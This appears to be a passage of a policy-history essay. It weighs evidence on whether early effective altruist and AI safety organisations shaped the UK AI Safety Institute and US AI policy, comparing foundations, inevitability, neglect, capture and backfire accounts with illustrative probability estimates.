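Tiratelli (2023), in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, described the network on 7 April 2023, before Sunak changed course. This evidence is more valuable than most because Tiratelli could not have been looking for people to blame for the summit. A source in the Cabinet Office spoke of a "revolving door" between the civil service and research centres such as FHI and CSER. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank behind *Future Proof*, was founded by two former civil servants and had more than £2 million a year. Jaan Tallinn supplied much of its money, and he and Dustin Moskovitz were among the donors who gave the parliamentary group for future generations £242,000.

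Tiratelli understates Open Philanthropy's largest grant to FHI by labelling a figure in pounds as dollars. The article also argues from the left against effective altruism in general, and much of it is about housing.

Later in 2023, a Politico Europe story about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's AI agenda brought the criticism to a wider audience. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the campaigning group The Citizens, cites the story's concerns about the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit the government had chosen as a summit partner. The Citizens investigated the taskforce's members and argued that their ties could lead them to neglect the harms AI was already causing.

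The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did not answer The Citizens' questions. The taskforce had said in its first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest. Hassabis defended the focus itself, telling reporters before the summit that nobody should "wait till the eve of AGI" to discuss its risks. Neither statement addresses the claim that this network changed what the government did.

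The table covers the main people. The earlier post or tie it lists for advisers and outside researchers is often something other than a job at one of the early organisations.

| Name | Earlier post or tie | Later post | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Early member of FHI's Governance of AI Program | Chief technology officer of the institute | Sandberg; TIME |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser to Open Philanthropy in 2017, while at OpenAI | Member of the taskforce | Byline Times |
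| David Krueger | Student of Yoshua Bengio, with about $2.3 million from effective altruist funders | Expert researcher on the taskforce | Byline Times |
| Yoshua Bengio | Scientific director of Mila, a research centre in Montreal | Member of the taskforce, then chair of the international scientific report | Byline Times; Ritchie and colleagues |
| Ian Hogarth | Technology entrepreneur | Chair of the taskforce, then of the institute | Ritchie and colleagues; TIME |
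| Matt Clifford | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First, an investment company | Vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board and Sunak's summit representative | Byline Times |
| Henry de Zoete | Vote Leave, the Brexit campaign | Adviser in Downing Street | Dunn |

Leung is the clearest example of someone moving from early work at FHI to a senior post in the institute. Christiano's connection was to the main funder. The three people closest to Sunak's decisions, Hogarth, Clifford and de Zoete, came from business and politics. This is evidence against the idea that FHI's former staff took over British policy, but those staff could still have supplied the arguments that better-connected people took to the prime minister.

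The Citizens also listed commercial ties. Google had given Mila about $10 million since 2016, and Hassabis had invested in Clifford's company. A critic can use financial links like these to argue that effective altruists captured the taskforce, or that Google did, but the links do not show which of them, if either, changed a decision.

### What a career can prove

Leung's appointment shows that someone with her background was available when the government needed her. It is much weaker evidence that early work led to the institute, because any new body of this kind would have had to recruit from a very small field. Suppose the institute had a 0.95 chance of hiring at least one former FHI researcher if early work had helped to create it, and a 0.8 chance if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, or 0.7 decibels, which would raise an assessor's belief that early work helped from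 30% to about 34%.

Someone else from an AI company might have taken the job instead. The government had few qualified people of its own. In 2021, when the scientist James Phillips, then a Downing Street adviser, tried to warn a group of MPs that AI models could carry someone's political views, one of them asked, "What's AI?" TIME reports that the institute hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Leung herself had worked at OpenAI after leaving Oxford, and the government may have wanted her for that experience more than for her years at FHI.

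Having someone else in the role would have mattered only if that person had acted differently. The institute tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and security officials would have wanted those tests in any case. It also tests whether models can act on their own and escape their creators' control. That concern was much more distinctive of FHI and its allies in 2017, so those tests are the best place to look for a difference. Comparing the taskforce's first work plans with each researcher's arrival date could show whether loss-of-control tests were planned before or after the people most likely to propose them arrived.

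The estimate depends on whether the assessor removes one person or the whole pre-2020 field, as some invented figures show. Suppose there was a 30% chance that the institute could not have replaced one such person with someone equally good, and a 40% chance that a weaker replacement would have left out the tests for loss of control. The chance that this one appointment secured those tests is then 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. If the assessor instead removes the whole pre-2020 field, most of the likely replacements disappear too, because they trained in the same places. If that raises the 30% to 80%, the result is 32%.

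Britain would probably have had some sort of AI taskforce without any early work, because the £100 million came before the meeting in May and before the taskforce turned to safety. A summit also seems likely, given Sunak's ambitions and the companies' encouragement. Early work made it more likely that both would be about catastrophic risk, and that the taskforce would become the institute, a permanent testing body, within months. As a rough judgement, the chance of such a body by the end of 2023, and not just an advisory one like the commission MPs had proposed in 2016, might have been a third without the earlier network.

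Emails between Downing Street and the companies from April to June 2023, and the advice officials gave Sunak before the May meeting, would improve that estimate more than further biographies would. If a briefing note recommended a testing body and cited GovAI, the case for influence would be much stronger. Private submissions could provide similar evidence. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wrote a joint response with OpenAI to a government review of computing, so researchers and a company at least sometimes gave ministers the same advice.

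### What has lasted

The institute continued after Sunak lost the July 2024 election to Labour, and in February 2025 the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to Fortune (2025), the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth insisted that it had focused on security from the start. Fortune disagreed, pointing out that Sunak had also given the institute societal risks to study and that it had invited grant applications on them.

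The government had dropped the subjects that the early safety organisations cared about least and their critics cared about most. The institute still worked on dangerous abilities and loss of control, so those early concerns lasted longer than the word "safety". That does not prove that ministers shared them. Security was also easier to defend in Washington, where the new administration disliked the older language.

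Other governments copied the British model. The institute (AISI) counted ten equivalent bodies about a year after its founding. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a later sharp turn in British policy, but also how the OECD has begun collecting risk management reports from AI companies, many of which had signed the Seoul summit commitments. In April 2026 Dunn, a critic of the government's enthusiasm for AI, wrote that people in the field still regarded the institute as a global leader. AISI was still testing the leading companies' newest models in December.

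Clifford now leads international affairs at Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. This is the kind of move between government and industry that The Citizens had worried about, though it cannot explain decisions he took in 2023.

Jade Leung told Perrigo, a TIME reporter, that the institute was the best single place for a company to have its models evaluated across a range of risks. But the institute can only evaluate models and, as the Washington think tank CEPA notes, cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has said that a voluntary system makes it hard not to depend on the companies' goodwill. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced them a year after taking office.

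## What insiders and critics say about early influence

Former FHI staff and the critics of Sunak's advisers want very different things from AI policy, but both believe that a small network had a large effect on it. Other people, including some inside the network, think the effect was small. Most of the argument is between five accounts:

- Foundations: early work prepared the ideas and people that later policy needed.
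- Inevitability: governments would have acted anyway once AI became impressive enough.
- Neglect: the movement preferred technical research and left policy and public communication until too late.
- Capture: a wealthy network put its own people and priorities into government.
- Backfire: early work helped to start or speed up the leading AI companies.

The foundations and capture accounts both assume that early work had a large influence on governments, and differ mainly over whether that influence was good. The inevitability and neglect accounts imply that the influence was smaller. The backfire account also assumes a large influence, but on companies rather than governments.

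### Foundations

Sandberg, who gives the fullest version of this account, recalls that many of FHI's topics once met with "sneers of derision" and became respectable some years later. He mentions that Toby Ord advised the UN secretary-general's office and contributed to the UN's 2020 Human Development Report, and that Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, quoted *The Precipice* to the General Assembly. Johnson's speech was about climate change, so the quotation is weak evidence of influence on AI policy.

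Sandberg admits that the list of FHI's topics "may look like claiming credit", and writes that many of the institute's associates did the "lion's share" of field-building. But the only failures he discusses are FHI's poor relations with the university, its clumsy messages to colleagues there and its growing pains. He mentions no recommendation that a government rejected, so readers can't tell how often FHI's policy work failed.

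Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the early work, was more cautious. Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) began with a historical model. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons when it broke up in 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had paid for a task force that wrote an influential report on the danger, and that November Congress passed the Nunn-Lugar Act to help secure and destroy the weapons.

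In this model, a funder prepares experts before a crisis so that politicians can call on them when it comes. If that happened with AI, we would expect years with little visible policy followed by a rush, which is what we saw. But we would expect the same timing if the shock of ChatGPT alone had caused the rush.

The only claim Open Philanthropy published about results was Muehlhauser's suspicion that some AI governance work, including work it had not funded, had improved the odds of a good outcome. A funder has an incentive to claim more, so this restraint makes the review more credible. But in 2020 there was hardly any policy on advanced AI to take credit for.

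The strongest objection to the foundations account is that an idea can become respectable because events bear it out. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds after seeing what new models could do, and ministers might have done the same even if FHI had never existed. Government papers from 2023 could settle much of this question. The foundations account would be much weaker if the officials who proposed testing bodies and compute thresholds had no ties to the early organisations and cited only the companies and the news.

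### Inevitability

Effective altruists argued in 2026 about whether the AI safety movement had made any difference. Sceptics pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had made dangerous machines familiar long before most people had heard of Bostrom. The Pope and the United Nations might have issued their warnings even without the movement, once language models improved so quickly. AI companies also have commercial reasons to study how their models work, since customers dislike products nobody can explain. The sceptics' most useful example was Australia, where the government, when considering an AI safety institute, talked mostly about deepfake pornography and lost jobs and much less about extinction.

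Defenders responded by listing what the movement had built or strengthened, such as government institutes, independent testers like METR and training programmes for new researchers. Many of the people involved had accepted lower pay or less glamorous work, so they may have been hard to replace. Defenders also thought that getting a policy early was worthwhile even if it would have come eventually. But their case for the movement's counterfactual influence tended to rest on a general impression that its people turn up in many important places. This is evidence that the movement contributed, but the sceptics were asking what would have happened without it.

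The films explain less than they appear to. *The Matrix* came out in 1999, and for more than two decades afterwards no government set up a body to test AI for loss of control. Officials can be familiar with an idea without knowing what to measure or whom to hire. The American research plan of 2016 and the British strategy of 2021 both discussed controlling advanced AI before ChatGPT existed, which also counts against the strongest form of this account. Officials did very little about it, though, as the sceptics would expect.

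Comparing countries would be the best test of whether later AI policy was inevitable. If governments that had never dealt with FHI, CSER or their successors had started testing for loss of control, that would look much more likely. But many of the newer institutes copied Britain's, so they are not independent cases. Even Australia is a doubtful example, because Good Ancestors, a group close to effective altruism, had lobbied its government.

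### Neglect

Some people think the early organisations could have influenced governments more if they had tried harder. In its 2016 submission to the White House, for instance, MIRI asked for research and advised against broad regulation. One insider recalls that in 2019 most readers of LessWrong, a forum where the movement discussed its ideas, would probably have considered Ord's dealings with the UN a waste of time.

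The same insider describes a discussion at FHI in about 2019 on the growing hostility between researchers in AI safety and those in AI ethics, who study problems such as bias and discrimination. He expected the quarrel to get much worse once worries about AI became mainstream. He suggested paying for people to attend each other's conferences, or writing papers that explained safety concerns in terms AI ethics researchers use. Nobody had time to do either, because FHI had dozens of topics that deserved their own organisation and each got about a fifth of one junior person's working week. A project on how to talk to the public about extinction stalled for the same reason.

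The quarrel did get worse. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, told Politico in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023) that he now calls his field "systems safety" because "AI safety" is "a tainted word". Some of the best-known critics of the funded fellows in Washington also came from the ethics side. It would have taken little effort to try a few conference visits, though they might not have changed these critics' minds.

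The strongest reply, and the insider's own explanation, is that the movement had too few people. Money was less of a problem. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* records more than $200 million in recommended grants across all its causes in 2019, while FHI left much of its largest grant unspent. Ord spent his time on *The Precipice*, which the insider still considers a better use of it because UN officials later read the book.

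The charge of neglecting the public is weaker still for FHI. Sandberg writes that the institute often worried about getting too much press coverage, which took up time and spread misunderstandings. British tabloids compared its warnings to Skynet, the hostile AI in *The Terminator*. Louder campaigning might also have provoked organised opposition sooner. Leicht thinks it had that effect in 2023 and 2024.

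FHI's old diaries would help show whether a shortage of people or a lack of interest limited its policy work. The charge of neglect would be fair if FHI turned down officials' requests for briefings while its researchers wrote technical papers, but not if staff accepted almost every invitation.

### Capture

To establish capture, a critic has to show that people in the network held influential posts, that they changed decisions, and that the changes served the donors instead of the public. Most of the published evidence is about who held the posts.

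Brendan Bordelon reported in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had in effect created in 2022, and had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping the Senate majority leader with AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

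Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that the network's focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also feared this focus would lead to licences for advanced AI, which only the largest companies could easily obtain. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

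Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. In an August 2022 document that Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. The document partly supports each side, and it is better evidence than their later statements because the funder wrote it before the controversy.

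Fortune (2023) summarised the story as an organisation "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" goes too far, since Horizon listed its fellows on its website, where Bordelon found many of them. But the link to Open Philanthropy was less obvious to someone who met a fellow in a Senate office.

#### Whether the fellows changed anything

Licensing is a useful test of the network's influence because it was the network's most ambitious proposal. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND said he had shared a licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff, and Jason Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which is unusually direct evidence that a member of Congress was listening. But Congress never passed a licensing law. In May 2024 the Senate's AI working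 group, which included the three senators with Horizon fellows, asked for $32 billion a year in research spending but did not propose licensing.

The failure in Congress doesn't rule out influence elsewhere, and RAND's work on Executive Order 14110 is a much stronger case. But the failure does suggest that a fellow's presence in an office is a poor predictor of what the office will do. Young's fellow worked mainly on biosecurity, and one at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a law about computer chips. Offices already interested in AI are also the most likely to want a fellow. Heinrich, for example, co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before his fellow arrived. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) still treats the fellow as demonstrating "direct institutional influence", because the senator later helped to lead the Senate's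 work on AI.

An assessor could compare offices that received a fellow with offices that asked for one but did not get one. If both groups later sponsored similar bills and asked similar questions in hearings, the fellowships probably changed very little.

#### Cruz, Sacks and the academic critics

While Jacobin attacked the network from the left over chip controls, Ted Cruz attacked it from the right. In July 2024 he wrote to four federal agencies. In his letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he noted that Biden's order had required more than 100 actions but that the government had hired only 150 people for AI work. He suggested that outsiders paid by donors might have done the rest of the work. That is possible, but the agencies' existing staff might also have done it.

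Cruz also grouped Dustin Moskovitz with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt's philanthropic organisation had indirectly paid people working in the White House science office. By Cruz's own account, that office was working on algorithmic discrimination, the kind of present-day harm that Raji thinks Moskovitz's network ignores. The two rich men used similar methods, but their beneficiaries worked on very different problems, so the method alone can't explain which policies a government adopts.

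In a September letter to RAND, Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies. This is wrong, because Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of its money. That November he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI should have registered as a foreign agent. Part of his evidence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), was that draft federal guidance on the misuse of AI cited GovAI several times. Those citations show that officials knew GovAI's work, but he treated them as a sign that it had shaped the guidance. He also accused GovAI of focusing on "left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among AI's risks. Raji made almost the opposite complaint about the wider network.

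Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that in November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for American distrust of AI. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that a few donors have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. He cited as evidence that the money had worked a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

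The two countries differ in so many ways that we can learn almost nothing about the donors from the poll. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, suggested a better test to Roytburg. If the donors had bought public opinion, we would expect the public to share their main concern, which is extinction. Most people worry much more about cheating, bias and losing their jobs.

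Some academic critics focus more on the movement's ideas. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and other beliefs under the label TESCREAL, and argue that these beliefs drive the race to build general AI. *High Tech, High Minded*, an article in Brown Political Review, criticizes the grouping as crude because the beliefs sometimes conflict. In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how the AI safety community sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Their work helps explain how a small community grew and spread into companies and government. Supporters of the foundations account could also cite it, since it describes successful field-building, though in less flattering terms than they would use.

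#### Which claims concern early work

Critics often combine events from before and after 2020. The table separates the main ones.

| What critics cite | Date | Relation to early work |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's first grant to CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre | 2016 | Early, but mainly for technical research |
| Its grant to OpenAI | 2017 | Early, but for technical research |
| Its founding grant to CSET | 2019 | Early policy work |
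| The first Horizon fellows | 2022 | Later |
| RAND's grants and its part in Biden's order | 2023 | Later |
| GovAI's activity in Washington | 2024 | Later, by a group that began at FHI |

The fellowship controversy therefore isn't direct evidence of what early work achieved. There may be an indirect link, since Zwetsloot worked at CSET before he co-founded Horizon. But Open Philanthropy would have had the money and motive to start a fellowship in 2022 even if CSET had never existed.

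### Backfire

The best evidence for this account comes from the founders of the companies. Sam Altman recommended *Superintelligence* on his blog in early 2015. That May he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman and Musk helped to found OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had done more than anyone else to speed up work on general AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind to get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted that work to stop, but he was in a position to know why he had started his own company.

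Three FHI researchers modelled a race between AI developers and found that a winner-takes-all contest could push them to put speed ahead of caution. Some people who took such warnings seriously then set up new competitors, each meant to be the careful one.

Safety researchers also helped make chatbots more useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, and OpenAI later used a version of the technique for ChatGPT. Christiano has since argued that others would soon have developed it anyway and that it probably had only a small effect on the pace of AI.

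The financial evidence is weaker. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was large for a charity, but Bordelon reports that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company by October 2023. Moskovitz did not invest in Anthropic until 2021. The Washington Examiner reports that he moved the stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

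The main reply is that powerful AI was coming anyway. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg wanted to build general AI before FHI held its first conference on the subject, Google already had a large AI laboratory, and Google's researchers invented the design behind today's language models in 2017. On this view, the movement mostly affected which companies led the race and how early it began. Even so, if the chatbot had arrived a year or two later, governments would have had more time to prepare.

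Parliamentary evidence and reports to ministers are very unlikely to have led anyone to start an AI company. Any harm came mainly from books, conferences, research and grants, so it matters most when an assessor asks what would have happened without the whole AI safety movement. In that case, the assessor can't safely assume that ChatGPT would still have been released when it was.

If the movement helped create an emergency, it gets more credit for the policy meant to deal with that emergency. In the invented example of a policy that depended on both early work and a shock, the policy had a probability of 0.80 with both causes and 0.50 with the shock alone, so early work added 0.30. Now suppose that without the movement the shock had only a 60% chance of arriving in time. The probability of the policy without the movement then falls to 0.6 × 0.50, or 0.30, and the movement's contribution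 rises to 0.50.

This account would be much weaker if letters or business plans showed that OpenAI's founders had decided to start the company before they worried about safety, or if there were evidence that a rival had been about to release a similar chatbot when OpenAI released its own.

### Motives and combinations

Almost everyone in this debate has something to gain from a large estimate of influence. Former staff want their work to have mattered, funders have to justify their grants, and British universities earn research money for impact. Campaigners need to convince donors that campaigning works. Opponents of regulation would like the public to see regulation as the project of a few billionaires, and campaigners for other causes can blame the same billionaires for taking up lawmakers' attention.

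Some people also have reasons to understate early influence. An effective altruist who would have preferred to spend the money on malaria nets may conclude too readily that AI policy work achieved nothing. Someone raising money for a new policy group can say that earlier groups neglected the work. Because the collapse of FTX damaged effective altruism's reputation, organisations that did have influence may prefer not to publicise it, so a denial from Horizon or RAND is also weak evidence.

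Agreement between a former insider and a hostile critic can be weak evidence that early influence was large. Suppose, for illustration, that each would call the influence large with a probability of 0.9 if it was large and 0.7 if it was small. Each statement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Even if the two statements are independent, together they would raise an assessor's belief in a large influence only from 30% to about 41%. Samuel Hammond, an economist who is friendly to the movement, and Torres, who left it, both told Politico that it had been effective, but their recollections of dates are more useful than those verdicts.

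Several of the accounts can be true together. The foundations and inevitability accounts are compatible if governments would have acted anyway but early work affected what they did. They conflict when both are about the same feature of the same policy. Early work could also have laid the foundations for better policy and helped to start the companies that made it urgent. The capture account depends on part of the foundations account, because somebody had to build the network, but it adds that donors benefited in ways that harmed the public. It conflicts with the inevitability account, since donors' money can't have produced a policy that the government would have adopted without it.

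Accounts of neglect and of capture can both be accurate if they describe different years. Hammond said in 2023 that Open Philanthropy and similar groups had begun to build a policy network nearly ten years earlier, when few others were paying attention. Torres, who left the movement in about 2018, remembers many conversations from around that time about how to get officials to take existential risk seriously at all, so the movement had probably not captured government by then.
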